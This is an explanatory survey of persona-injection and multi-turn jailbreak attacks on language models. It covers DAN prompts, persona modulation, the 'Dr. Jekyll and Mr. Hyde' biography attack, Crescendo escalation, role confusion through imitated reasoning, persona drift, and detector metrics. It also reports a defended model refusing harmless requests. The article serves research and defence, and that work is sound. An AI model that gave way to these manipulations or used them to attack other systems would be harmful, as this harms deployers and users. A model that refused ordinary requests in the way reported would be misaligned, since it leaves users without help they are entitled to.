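# Persona-injection attacks in multi-turn conversations with language models: mechanism, testing and detection

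## What persona injection is and what its terms mean

Persona injection is an attempt to make a language model drop the persona its developer or deployer gave it and adopt another. A persona is the consistent role, character or set of traits that a model takes on in its answers, such as a patient tutor, a formal bank assistant or a cartoon pirate. The attacker works only through text that the model reads. The oldest versions use one message that tells the model to be someone else. Later versions spread the change over several turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it.

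### How a model receives a conversation

Chat software joins all the messages so far into one continuous string of text, and the model replies by continuing that string. Role labels divide the string into stretches and record who supplied each one. They are unrelated to roles in the theatrical sense, which are a kind of persona. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, the common labels are "system" for instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's own. Systems that use tools or write out their reasoning add further labels. The markers that encode these labels differ between models, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs far worse with the wrong ones.

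The labels "User:" and "Assistant:" began as a formatting trick. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), people who used GPT-3 around 2020 typed them into their prompts because the model might otherwise continue a question with another question. In 2022, ChatGPT moved the labels into software, where users couldn't edit them.

The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so the application must send the full conversation history, including the model's replies, with every request. (The exception is message threads, a beta feature in which the service holds the conversation for a short while.) Anthropic also notes that developers may insert synthetic assistant messages that Claude did not write. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, but it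 means that the history is only as trustworthy as whoever assembles it. Ye and colleagues point out that if someone deletes a turn, the model has no record of that exchange.

Parts of the string carry different levels of authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarizes several vendors' documents as a ranking. The developer's hard rules come first, then system prompts, then the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool results have no authority to give instructions. Vendors disagree about the assistant's own earlier turns, which they rank low or leave out. Under this ranking, a user's message should not override a persona set in the system prompt.

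### Who sets a persona, and how one can slip

Two parties set a model's persona. The developer trains in a default persona, the assistant that answers when nobody has asked for anything else. The deployer, the company or person who builds a product on the model, usually sets a persona in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a one-sentence system prompt turns a model into a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate.

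*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as a consistent configuration of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A standard questionnaire can measure a persona defined this way, but the definition leaves out anything the five traits do not capture, such as a fictional biography or a profession.

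An assigned persona might give way without any open attack, as in this invented example. A school deploys a mathematics tutor whose system prompt describes it as patient, polite and encouraging. In the first turn, a student asks for help with fractions and adds that the tutor can skip the compliments, which feel fake. The tutor complies and becomes drier. In the second turn, the student gets a sum wrong, jokes about how silly the mistake was and asks whether the tutor agrees, and the tutor joins in. In the third turn, the student says that this was the funniest explanation so far and submits another sum, and the tutor replies with a sharper joke, now at the student's expense. In the fourth turn, the student submits a wrong answer without mentioning tone, and the tutor responds with contempt.

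Experiments would be needed to establish whether a particular model would follow this path, but the example shows why detection is difficult. A detector is any program that labels a message, reply or conversation as an attack or a failure. A sincere student could have written any one of the four messages, or even all of them, and the most innocent message comes just before the worst reply. If a sincere student did write them all, the change would be persona drift, which is a change of persona during a conversation, with or without an attacker. Persona injection requires someone who is trying to cause the change, and the transcript may not show whether there was such a person.

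### Three neighbouring ideas

A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to obtain content that the training taught it to refuse. The term is defined by this goal, and persona injection can be a means to it. Many jailbreaks, for example, assign the model a character who has no rules. But a jailbreak can also use a cipher or an argument and leave the persona alone, and persona injection can have other results. The tutor above is unpleasant and useless to the school, but it produces nothing that safety training forbids.

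Prompt injection is a broader term than persona injection. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers any crafted input that makes a model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, in which a third party plants text in an email, web page or tool result that the model later reads. In everyday use, "prompt injection" often means only the indirect kind. Indirect injection is defined by how the text reaches the model, whereas persona injection is defined by what the text tries to change. For example, a web page with a planted instruction to forward a file is indirect injection but not persona injection, because it leaves the assistant's persona unchanged. If the planted text also introduced a new persona, it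 would be both.

Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as injection only if it overrides an instruction from an application or a user, so their definition excludes an attack on a model with no system prompt. Such an attack still counts as persona injection, because the developer had given the model a persona in training.

The third related case is a person who claims a role, such as a user who poses as an administrator. The false identity belongs to the speaker, and the model's persona does not change. Published work has confused this with persona injection. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a model as a security analyst that reads computer logs, and used the name "persona hijack" for log entries containing forged notes from a security administrator. The model remained a security analyst, so their figures measure deference to false authority and are not evidence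 about persona injection.

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, makes the same distinction. It sorts injected text by construction, meaning which part of the text the attacker alters to gain compliance while keeping the underlying request fixed. It has six classes, and one attack can combine several.

| PIAtlas class | What the attacker alters | Where it touches personas |
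|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling the deployer's instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | Invented earlier turns, including assistant turns |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | A persona instruction in code or another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A human's claimed role; small agreements that lead to larger ones |
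| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model acts | A persona given to the model |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A compulsory opening for the reply |

Under scenario framing, PIAtlas lists several kinds of persona that the text states explicitly: an AI without restrictions, a special operating mode, a villain, a split into a safe and an unfiltered self, a set of traits, and a job. The tutor's student never tells the tutor to become anyone, so probably none of the four messages would pass the test for this class. PIAtlas also labels each turn separately and leaves the way an attack is spread over turns out of its taxonomy, treating it as a matter of delivery. It therefore works well for declared personas but has no category for a persona that emerges only from the conversation as a whole.

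The data behind it have the same limit, since each record is a single attack text. Scenario framing appears in 13.6% of the 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and in about 4% of a further 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. A language model labeled the records, and on 300 of them its agreement with the first author's blind labels was 0.97 for classes, where 1 is perfect. Scenario framing also includes simulations, fiction and games, so personas account for at most these shares. Four benchmarks commonly used to test defenses for AI agents, AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, contain no scenario framing, so their scores don't measure how well a defense handles persona attacks.

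### What attackers want and how they get in

An attacker may use a new persona to get forbidden content, in which case success depends on what the model finally produces. Or the attacker may want to damage the deployed persona itself. Sandhan and colleagues, whose PHISH attack reverses an assigned personality, describe an adversary who erodes a deployed persona to degrade the user's experience and so harm the deployer's service. They have in mind tutoring, mental health and customer support, where a cold or erratic persona does damage even if every sentence would pass a content filter. A test that checks only for forbidden output can miss this second kind of attack.

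An attacker can inject a persona by two routes. The simpler is through the user's own messages, which anyone with access to the chat can write. The other is by tampering with the conversation history. Applications normally resend the whole conversation, so someone who misuses the programming interface or compromises a connected service can alter what the model receives as its past. Sandhan and colleagues test a restrained version of this attack, in which the attacker adds text only on the user's side and leaves the system prompt and the assistant's replies unchanged. A more powerful intruder could rewrite the replies too. Instructions in assistant turns may have little authority, but Ye and colleagues observe that past assistant text sets the future persona. A tutor model with three contemptuous replies in its history may therefore continue in the same tone.

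Tampering with the message list differs from typing an imaginary dialogue into a single message, which PIAtlas classifies as structural spoofing. Providers generally break up role markers that a user types, so the model receives them as ordinary characters, whereas a forged entry in the message list arrives with a genuine role label.

### Probes, success rates and detection scores

The word "probe" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A red-team probe is a prepared test, either one message or a whole conversation, that tries to provoke a specific failure in the model under test, called the target model. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

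The "role probes" of Ye and colleagues are activation probes. The researchers wrapped neutral snippets of web text in every role label in turn, then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations at the model's middle layers. Because the words were the same in every copy of a snippet, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. Using this classifier, they found that a text's writing style can outweigh its actual label.

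Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed by a study's own criterion. In one condition, Pandey and Bhujang planted forged authority notes in 120 malicious log entries, and the model labeled about 82 of the entries harmless, a rate of 0.68. With only 120 entries, the rate is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way, so another attack with a rate of 0.63 would not be clearly weaker.

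The criterion for success matters at least as much as the sample. When Pandey and Bhujang asked the same model for written summaries and used a different attack, a forged end to the log entry, none of the summaries labeled the entry harmless outright. The attack never succeeded by that criterion, but 96% of the summaries left out the intrusion, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. Choosing a criterion is even harder for personas, because someone must decide how contemptuous a tutor has to become before the attack counts as successful.

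Evaluating a detector requires at least two numbers. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, so a detector that flags 45 out of 50 attacks has a recall of 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, so 4 out of 200 gives 2%. Both are needed because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. When attacks are rare, even a detector with good scores can raise more false alarms than it catches attacks. If a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and ten of them are attacks, this detector would catch about nine and raise about 200 false alarms.

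Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a conversation counts as an attack. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless conversations score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. No threshold separates these two groups, because the harmless conversation at 0.6 scores higher than the attack at 0.4. The operator must therefore accept at least one false alarm or miss at least one attack.

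All of these rates also depend on the unit counted, such as a message or a whole conversation. If its errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages will raise at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless twenty-message conversations.

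## From one-message personas to personas built over several turns, 2022 to 2024

People began sharing one-message personas on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". In a DAN prompt, the user tells the model that it is now a different AI, repeats that this AI is exempt from the developer's rules, and demands that the model stay in character. Some versions add a game in which DAN loses points for every refusal.

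Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by wording and found eleven large families. The original DAN family first appears in their data on January 8, 2023. Prompts in later families told the model to pretend to be in a "developer mode", play a second self that contradicts its normal answers, or act inside a fictional world. Most of this was amateur work, since 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once.

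Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each family with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 0.685, and the best prompt reached 0.998. The jailbreaks don't account for all of that average, because the model answered 41% of the questions without one. Many of them concerned topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which it seldom refused. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 0.053 without a jailbreak to 0.517 with one. These averages also cover all eleven families, including one that claims a special exception to the rules, so they don't isolate the effect of a persona.

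The prompts did not work for long. Their average success rate was 0.671 on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but fell to 0.103 on the November version. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was combined with one of the prompts that had stopped working, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against them. Paraphrasing restored part of the effect, raising the best prompt's success rate from 0.477 to as much as 0.857. The safeguard apparently detected familiar wording, which is easier than detecting an attempt to change the persona.

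### Persona modulation: a second model writes the character

DAN is one character for every purpose, whereas the attack in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) fits the character to the request. The attacker picks a category of harm and a question that the model would normally refuse, then looks for a persona that would be willing to answer it, such as an "Aggressive Propagandist" for disinformation. The attacker then writes a prompt that steers the target model into that persona. The whole process took one to four hours by hand. Shah and colleagues automated most of it with GPT-4, which could produce an attack in seconds.

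The researchers tested 43 categories of harm, with 45 replies per category from each model. The share of replies that a GPT-4 classifier flagged as harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B, an open model, and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2. The true rates were probably higher, because the classifier missed about a third of the harmful replies in a sample they labeled by hand.

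For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the experiment put the persona in the system prompt, which people using someone else's chatbot cannot edit. (Claude 2 had no system prompt at the time, so it received the persona in a user message.) Shah and colleagues argued, with examples, that a persona can get the model to help with multi-step tasks over a whole conversation, but their percentages do not measure this because the experiment scored only the first reply to each question.

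### "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde": a biography and a conversation

The "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde" attack, first posted in December 2023 and later extended to newer models, does not change the system prompt and uses only messages that an ordinary user could send.

The attack has two stages. In one session, the attacker has a chatbot write the biography of a fictional character whose life and flaws would make him willing to help with a particular kind of wrongdoing. The attacker then gives the biography to the target model in a new session, so the target has no record of why the attacker wanted it, and talks to the target in character. The attacker asks questions as part of the role-play, then follows up to get more detail. Either a person or another language model can run the conversation.

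The target model normally wrote its own character, on the theory that models imagine a given personality differently. But a character written by one model could also work on another. Gemini, for example, refused to write a malicious hacker character but played one that ChatGPT had written.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.5-flash and covered 40 scenarios, ten each on physical harm, malware, fraud and hate speech. The researchers compared the full attack with three weaker conditions. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the model supplied dangerous content, including replies with a disclaimer. A range means the researchers tried several names.

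| What the model was asked to be | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini-1.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| A person with an ordinary name | 4 to 5 | 13 to 14 |
| A person with a name invented for a malicious character | 2 to 27 | 27 to 31 |
| A malicious character with a full biography | 38 | 40 |

Role-play alone had some effect, especially on Gemini, but the character mattered more. A name alone could produce much of the effect if the model associated it with villains. But when GPT-3.5-turbo was given just the name of one malicious character, which included the title "Dr.", it produced dangerous content in only four scenarios.

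The bottom row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the test paired each biography only with the questions in its own field but paired each name with all 40. The criterion was also fairly generous to the attacker, since an attack counted as soon as the model began to comply, and some of the replies were general. No condition supplied the biography without the conversation, so the figures can't show how much the extra turns contributed.

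Two observations suggest that the conversation did matter. In some sessions, the user never told the model to become the character but addressed it as someone in the character's world would, and the model answered in character. The model also dropped the persona when a request was openly harmful.

The researchers' proposed defense also uses personas. They first put a single virtuous character in the system prompt, but couldn't find a good balance between strict versions, which refused all role-play, and lenient ones, which failed to stop the attack. In some fictional scenarios, the model wrote the virtuous character into the plot instead of treating it as a guide. They then tried a panel of experts, including a lawyer, an ethical hacker and a specialist in medical ethics, and instructed the model to answer as if the panel were reviewing each reply.

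The main test of the panel used 160 one-message jailbreaks, made from four templates and the same 40 scenarios. Without a defense, 114 of these worked on GPT-3.5-turbo and 89 on Gemini-1.5-flash. The panel blocked 106 of the 114 (93%) but only 33 of the 89 (37%). It also made three previously failed attacks on Gemini succeed.

Those percentages are weak evidence about the multi-turn attack. To test that attack, the researchers mostly replayed conversations that had worked before, and a replay cannot adapt to a defended model as a real attacker would. ChatGPT generally refused to play the malicious character, while Gemini was easier to persuade. Starting over with a new biography also became harder, because the defended ChatGPT would no longer write one and Gemini sometimes refused too. The defense also hindered harmless users. A defended model would not explain how to make a fire until the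 user specified a campfire.

### Crescendo: escalation without a persona

A few months later, Microsoft researchers introduced Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that needs no character (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*). The attacker starts with an innocent question about a topic related to the forbidden task. In each later message, the attacker refers to something in the model's last reply and asks for slightly more. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

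They examined the effect of individual turns on LLaMA-2 70b, an open model whose word probabilities they could read. They chose a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of one particular word, and the third for a paragraph that used "it". They measured compliance as the probability that the reply to the last message would open with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually began a refusal.

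With all three messages, this probability was 99.9%. Without the first message, it fell to 17.3%. It fell below 1% if the last message used the word itself instead of "it", even with the rest of the conversation in place. This is one example on one model, and it measures how a reply begins rather than what it contains. Still, it suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from the model's own earlier text.

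In manual tests on seven chat systems, Russinovich and colleagues succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of system and task, with up to four attempts at each. They then built an automated version in which GPT-4 plays the attacker for up to ten turns. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the conversation and tries another. On 50 standard harmful tasks, the average success rate was 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini-Pro, compared with 40.0% and 42.4% for the best competing methods. At least one run in ten succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks for GPT-4 and on all 50 for Gemini-Pro. GPT-4 also judged the results, but the researchers checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

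Crescendo gradually escalates the request over several turns, whereas "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde" uses them to change the persona that answers it. Suppose a student wants a school's AI mathematics tutor to provide complete homework solutions, which its system prompt forbids. To escalate, the student asks for a hint, then the first line, then the next line, and finally a neat copy of everything so far. The tutor stays patient and polite throughout. To inject a persona, the student draws the tutor into playing a bored older cousin who does everyone's homework, then asks for the complete solutions outright.

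Real conversations can mix escalation and role-play. An escalating conversation may also make the model's tone angrier or cruder, and a role-play may move toward its goal in small steps. Some Crescendo tasks asked for text in a fictional person's voice, but the model was writing that character into an article and could keep its own persona. A detector that performs well on Crescendo has therefore shown that it can follow a changing request, but it may never have been tested on a changing persona.

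### What became harder for a filter

A DAN prompt names the new persona, tells the model to ignore its rules and usually asks the forbidden question, all in one message, so a filter that checks one message at a time can in principle catch it. The filters available in 2023 did this badly. Shen and colleagues tested NeMo-Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit whose jailbreak check examines the user's message, and it lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by only 0.019. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks the model's reply, lowered it by 0.091. One difficulty is that harmless users also ask models to play characters. When Shen and colleagues mapped the collected prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for role-play and games.

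Spreading the attack over several turns removes some of the evidence these filters had. In "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde", the biography can look like notes for a thriller, and the later questions make full sense only to someone who knows which character is answering. In Crescendo, the decisive message may be a request to write a paragraph using "it". A filter would need the earlier turns to interpret these later messages, which is why some later methods score a conversation across turns.

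A filter on replies is less affected, since forbidden content looks much the same however the attacker obtained it. Google's output filter reacted to two of the ten tasks in the manual Crescendo tests on Gemini Pro. But a reply filter can miss damage to the persona, such as the tutor's contempt.

### How later models responded

All of these rates are for specific models, most of which their developers have since replaced. Such rates can go out of date quickly, as those for the DAN prompts did in November 2023. The character-based attack kept working for longer. In the extended tests of "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde", it succeeded in 39 of 40 scenarios on GPT-4o-mini and in all 40 on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. The paper also reports success on Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek V3, but from only two cases. Results for role-play on 2026 models come from red-team probes, which use different attacks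 and criteria.

There is evidence that a defense can work against single-message attacks and still fail against escalation over several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a model with circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. In the 2025 paper, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The gap is probably not exact, because the figures come from different studies and the automated judge's ratings of success sometimes differed from the researchers' own. The test included no persona attacks, so it doesn't show whether circuit breakers would work better against a character built up over several turns.

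## Why a long conversation can displace an assigned persona

A model can lose its assigned persona during a long conversation even when nobody attacks it. An attacker who works over several turns may therefore only have to steer a change that was likely to happen anyway. Researchers have measured this drift fairly well, but its causes are less certain.

### Drift without an attacker

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. They wrote 100 system prompts in five categories. Some assigned a character, while others set a language, an answer format or facts to remember. Each prompt came with a test question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the instruction to reply in French, for example, the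 program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. To test a chatbot at a given turn, they replaced its partner's message with the test question and left the earlier conversation unchanged.

In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. The chatbot under test also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. The researchers repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions did not account for the drift. Both models are now old, and most of the system prompts had nothing to do with character.

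This design cannot separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of talking to another chatbot. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used fixed lists of user messages instead. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat. They also ran each model with no persona for comparison.

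In their method, dialogue conditioning, the researchers first generate a conversation of more than 100 turns in which the model replies to user messages in character. They then cut it at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation. Finally, they place each of the resulting histories before every question in a set of standard tests and record the model's answer. The questions and the system prompt stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the history. This takes much less computation than holding a new 100-turn conversation for every question.

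The researchers used two kinds of dialogue. Persona-directed dialogues are interviews about the character's life and tastes. Goal-oriented dialogues consist of ordinary requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a recipe or a travel plan. The table shows how the models with a persona changed as the dialogues got longer.

| Measure | Persona-directed dialogue | Goal-oriented dialogue |
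|---|---|---|
| Persona fidelity | Fell | Fell further |
| Quality of answers to general instructions | Rose toward the no-persona level | Rose, then fell |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | Rose toward the no-persona level | Rose toward the no-persona level |
| Refusal of safe requests | Rose | No similar rise |

Persona fidelity here covers the character's knowledge, style and consistency. Big Five personality scores also moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a persona. The wording of the answers changed in the same direction. Some combinations of words distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one, and the researchers found 41% fewer of these after the full dialogue than at the start. Even the longest dialogue fit well within every model's context limit. Larger models lost less of the persona but still lost some.

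At the start, before the persona faded, models with a persona answered more unsafe requests and refused more safe ones than the same models without one. They also generally followed instructions less well, although on a stricter test of exact constraints most of the changes over time were not statistically significant.

These results have three limitations. A language model did most of the scoring, and on 250 ratings its agreement with one of the researchers was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Conversations of 100 turns are also rare. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Finally, the test data contained no persona attacks.

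Without an attack, these models drifted back to their default persona, which refuses unsafe requests more often. This drift partly helps an attacker who only wants to ruin the deployed persona, but not one who wants forbidden content and so has to move the model toward some other persona. Because a deployed persona can fade without an attack, a detector cannot treat fading as proof of one.

### The model may continue the patterns in its context

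Language models can learn a pattern from examples in their input and continue it, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In a conversation, the earlier messages serve as the examples.

The chatbots that took on their partners' instructions are evidence for this explanation. So is the Crescendo experiment on LLaMA-2, in which the model became much less likely to comply when Russinovich and colleagues removed an earlier turn. The explanation also fits the results in *Persistent Personas?*, where fidelity fell less in interviews than in the other kind of dialogue. An interview fills the history with replies in character, which gives the model more of the persona to continue.

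However, copying alone does not explain why fidelity fell in the interviews, because a model that only continued the pattern of its earlier replies should have stayed in character. Something else must have pulled it back toward its default persona. These experiments also were not designed to isolate copying. The PHISH attack by Sandhan and colleagues, which adds text to the user's side of the history, tests copying more directly.

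### The system prompt may lose influence

The system prompt may also lose influence as other text accumulates. Whenever a model produces a word or part of a word, it gives every earlier piece of text an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-word system prompt would receive 10% of the total in a 1,000-word conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-word one.

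Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of their main test model. Their example comes from one of the model's many attention heads, the components that calculate how attention is distributed. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had been spread evenly across the text, the share would have declined smoothly as the conversation grew, so new user messages seem to matter more than length alone. The researchers note that they showed only that attention and obedience fell together, and they call the causal link a hypothesis.

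The researchers tested the hypothesis by forcing the model to give the system prompt more attention. If the prompt normally receives a share π of the model's attention, their method raises that share to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its system prompt more closely, though stronger settings lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before user messages also helped. At settings that reduced accuracy by a similar amount, repetition worked better late in the conversation and the attention method worked better early on.

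These results make it more plausible that lost attention contributes to drift, but they don't prove it, because extra attention might strengthen any instruction, including one that had not faded.

Ye and colleagues found a different weakness in system prompts. They used activation probes to estimate how strongly gpt-oss-20b, an open model, represented each piece of text as part of the system prompt. Text at the beginning scored close to 100% even without a role label, and the score fell rapidly with distance from the start. A correctly labeled system prompt that began 100 tokens (words or parts of words) into the text scored only about 5%. In 160 cases where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the balance between the system and user scores predicted which one the model would follow (AUROC 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from length).

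This could explain why a persona description near the end of a long system prompt has less effect, but it does not directly explain drift over many turns. These models process text from left to right, so later messages cannot change how the model represented an earlier system prompt, only how much the model uses it.

The return to default behavior in *Persistent Personas?* is consistent with the system prompt losing influence. But fidelity still fell faster in the goal-oriented dialogues after the researchers controlled for the amount of text, so the content of the conversation must matter too.

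### A small test of periodic reminders

If an opening instruction loses influence as a conversation goes on, reminders along the way should work better than the instruction alone. A pilot study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, offers limited evidence on this. It compared three policies: periodic grounding, which intervenes at intervals during the conversation; a single framing that gives the model a safety-minded persona; and no intervention. The study ran one 12-turn conversation per policy for each of nine synthetic profiles, which appear to describe simulated users, making 27 conversations in total.

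Two language models scored how far the assistant had endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Its average was 0.03 points lower than with the single persona framing, but the interval for that difference ran from 0.20 points lower to 0.18 points higher, so the study found no sign that reminders worked better than one opening instruction.

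This is weak evidence against fading. Twelve turns may be too few for an instruction to lose much influence, and nine profiles are too few to support general conclusions. The judges may have had clues about which policy they were scoring. The researchers removed the intervention prompts from the transcripts, but a classifier could identify the policy from the assistant's text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues scored agreement with unsupported beliefs, which a model could avoid even if it had completely lost its assigned persona.

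### The model may judge who is speaking by style

The third explanation builds on the finding by Ye and colleagues that writing style can outweigh role labels. They first applied their activation probes, which had learned only the effect of the labels, to an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. This model writes its reasoning under a separate label before it replies. The reasoning text averaged 85% for the reasoning role with the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning text still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

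They then repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models, this time putting all the text under the label for tool results, which should mark it as outside data. User-written text still scored between 76% and 88% for the user role, and model-written text scored between 85% and 98% for the assistant role. When style and label disagreed, the models' internal states mostly followed style.

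To test whether this affects behavior, the researchers devised an attack that places text resembling the model's own reasoning in a user message or tool result. They paired each of 313 harmful requests with two versions of the imitation reasoning, one in the model's style and one making the same argument in ordinary prose. Across the models tested, the average attack success rate was 61% with the model's style and 10% with ordinary prose.

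The internal scores also predicted which attacks on gpt-oss-20b would work. The researchers grouped all 626 attempts by how strongly the model represented the inserted text as its own reasoning. In the lowest group, 9% succeeded, compared with 90% in the highest. The activation probes could predict this before the model had written anything.

A second experiment kept the attacker's command the same and changed only the text around it. The command told an AI agent to send a private file to an outside server, and the researchers hid it in web pages using 212 framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group where the command scored lowest for the user role to 70% in the group where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role each framing claimed.

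This is strong evidence that role confusion contributes to these attacks, at least in gpt-oss-20b. How far the finding extends is less certain, because the method requires access to a model's activations and the researchers could not apply it to closed models. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack. They believe these models have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning but still do not track roles correctly.

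The attacks in these experiments sought harmful answers or a stolen file, not a change of persona, so the connection with persona injection is an inference from the models' tendency to represent assistant-like text as their own, even when it is mislabeled. If a model's past replies help set its persona, an attacker may be able to supply convincing substitutes without access to the real replies. Ye and colleagues also speculate, as an idea for future research, that an enthusiastic product page could make a shopping assistant more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend the product.

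### When extra turns would help an attacker

Two of these explanations directly predict that a longer conversation helps the attacker. If the model copies patterns, each turn that displays the new persona gives it another example to copy, but neutral turns don't help the attacker. If the system prompt's influence fades as the conversation grows, every turn, even a neutral one, weakens the assigned persona. But fading doesn't supply a replacement, so the model should return to its default persona unless something else pushes it toward the attacker's.

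Role confusion can occur within a single message, as it did in the attack on reasoning, but more turns might add to it. Ye and colleagues found that the score for the reasoning role started low and rose as the model processed more of the imitated reasoning. They suggest that a similar build-up could explain why some attacks work better over long contexts, but they did not test this.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by changing the content of the history while keeping its length constant. Suppose the attacker wants to make the patient mathematics tutor contemptuous. Each version of the history would end with the same neutral question. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation would predict on its own.

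| History before the question | Copying patterns | Fading system prompt | Judging speakers by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | Stays patient | Moves toward default | Stays patient |
| Contempt in the student's own voice | Becomes contemptuous | Moves toward default | Stays mostly patient |
| Contempt in the tutor's style, under the user label | Becomes contemptuous | Moves toward default | Becomes contemptuous |
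| Contempt in the tutor's real replies | Becomes contemptuous | Moves toward default | Becomes contemptuous |

The experimenters would need to score each reply against the patient tutor, the model's default persona and the contemptuous tutor. A single score for lost patience would not distinguish a return to the default from a successful attack. They could also track the change inside the model by measuring its activations along directions that correspond to particular traits.

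Two further changes would strengthen the test. The first is to run every version at several lengths, because if fading is the cause, enough ordinary lessons should also weaken the persona. The second is to repeat the system prompt just before the final question in half of the runs. This reminder should restore the tutor's patience if fading had made it drift to its default. If the tutor remained contemptuous, the examples in the history would be the more likely cause.

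The results might not fit any single column, because more than one explanation could be true at once. The system prompt's influence could fade, weakening the assigned persona, while the conversation supplies examples of a new one, and style could determine which examples the model treats as its own. The boundary between copying and role confusion is also unclear. Ye and colleagues ask whether outside text influences a model's persona through the same mechanism as in-context learning.

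## Reversing an assigned personality through conversation history: the PHISH experiments

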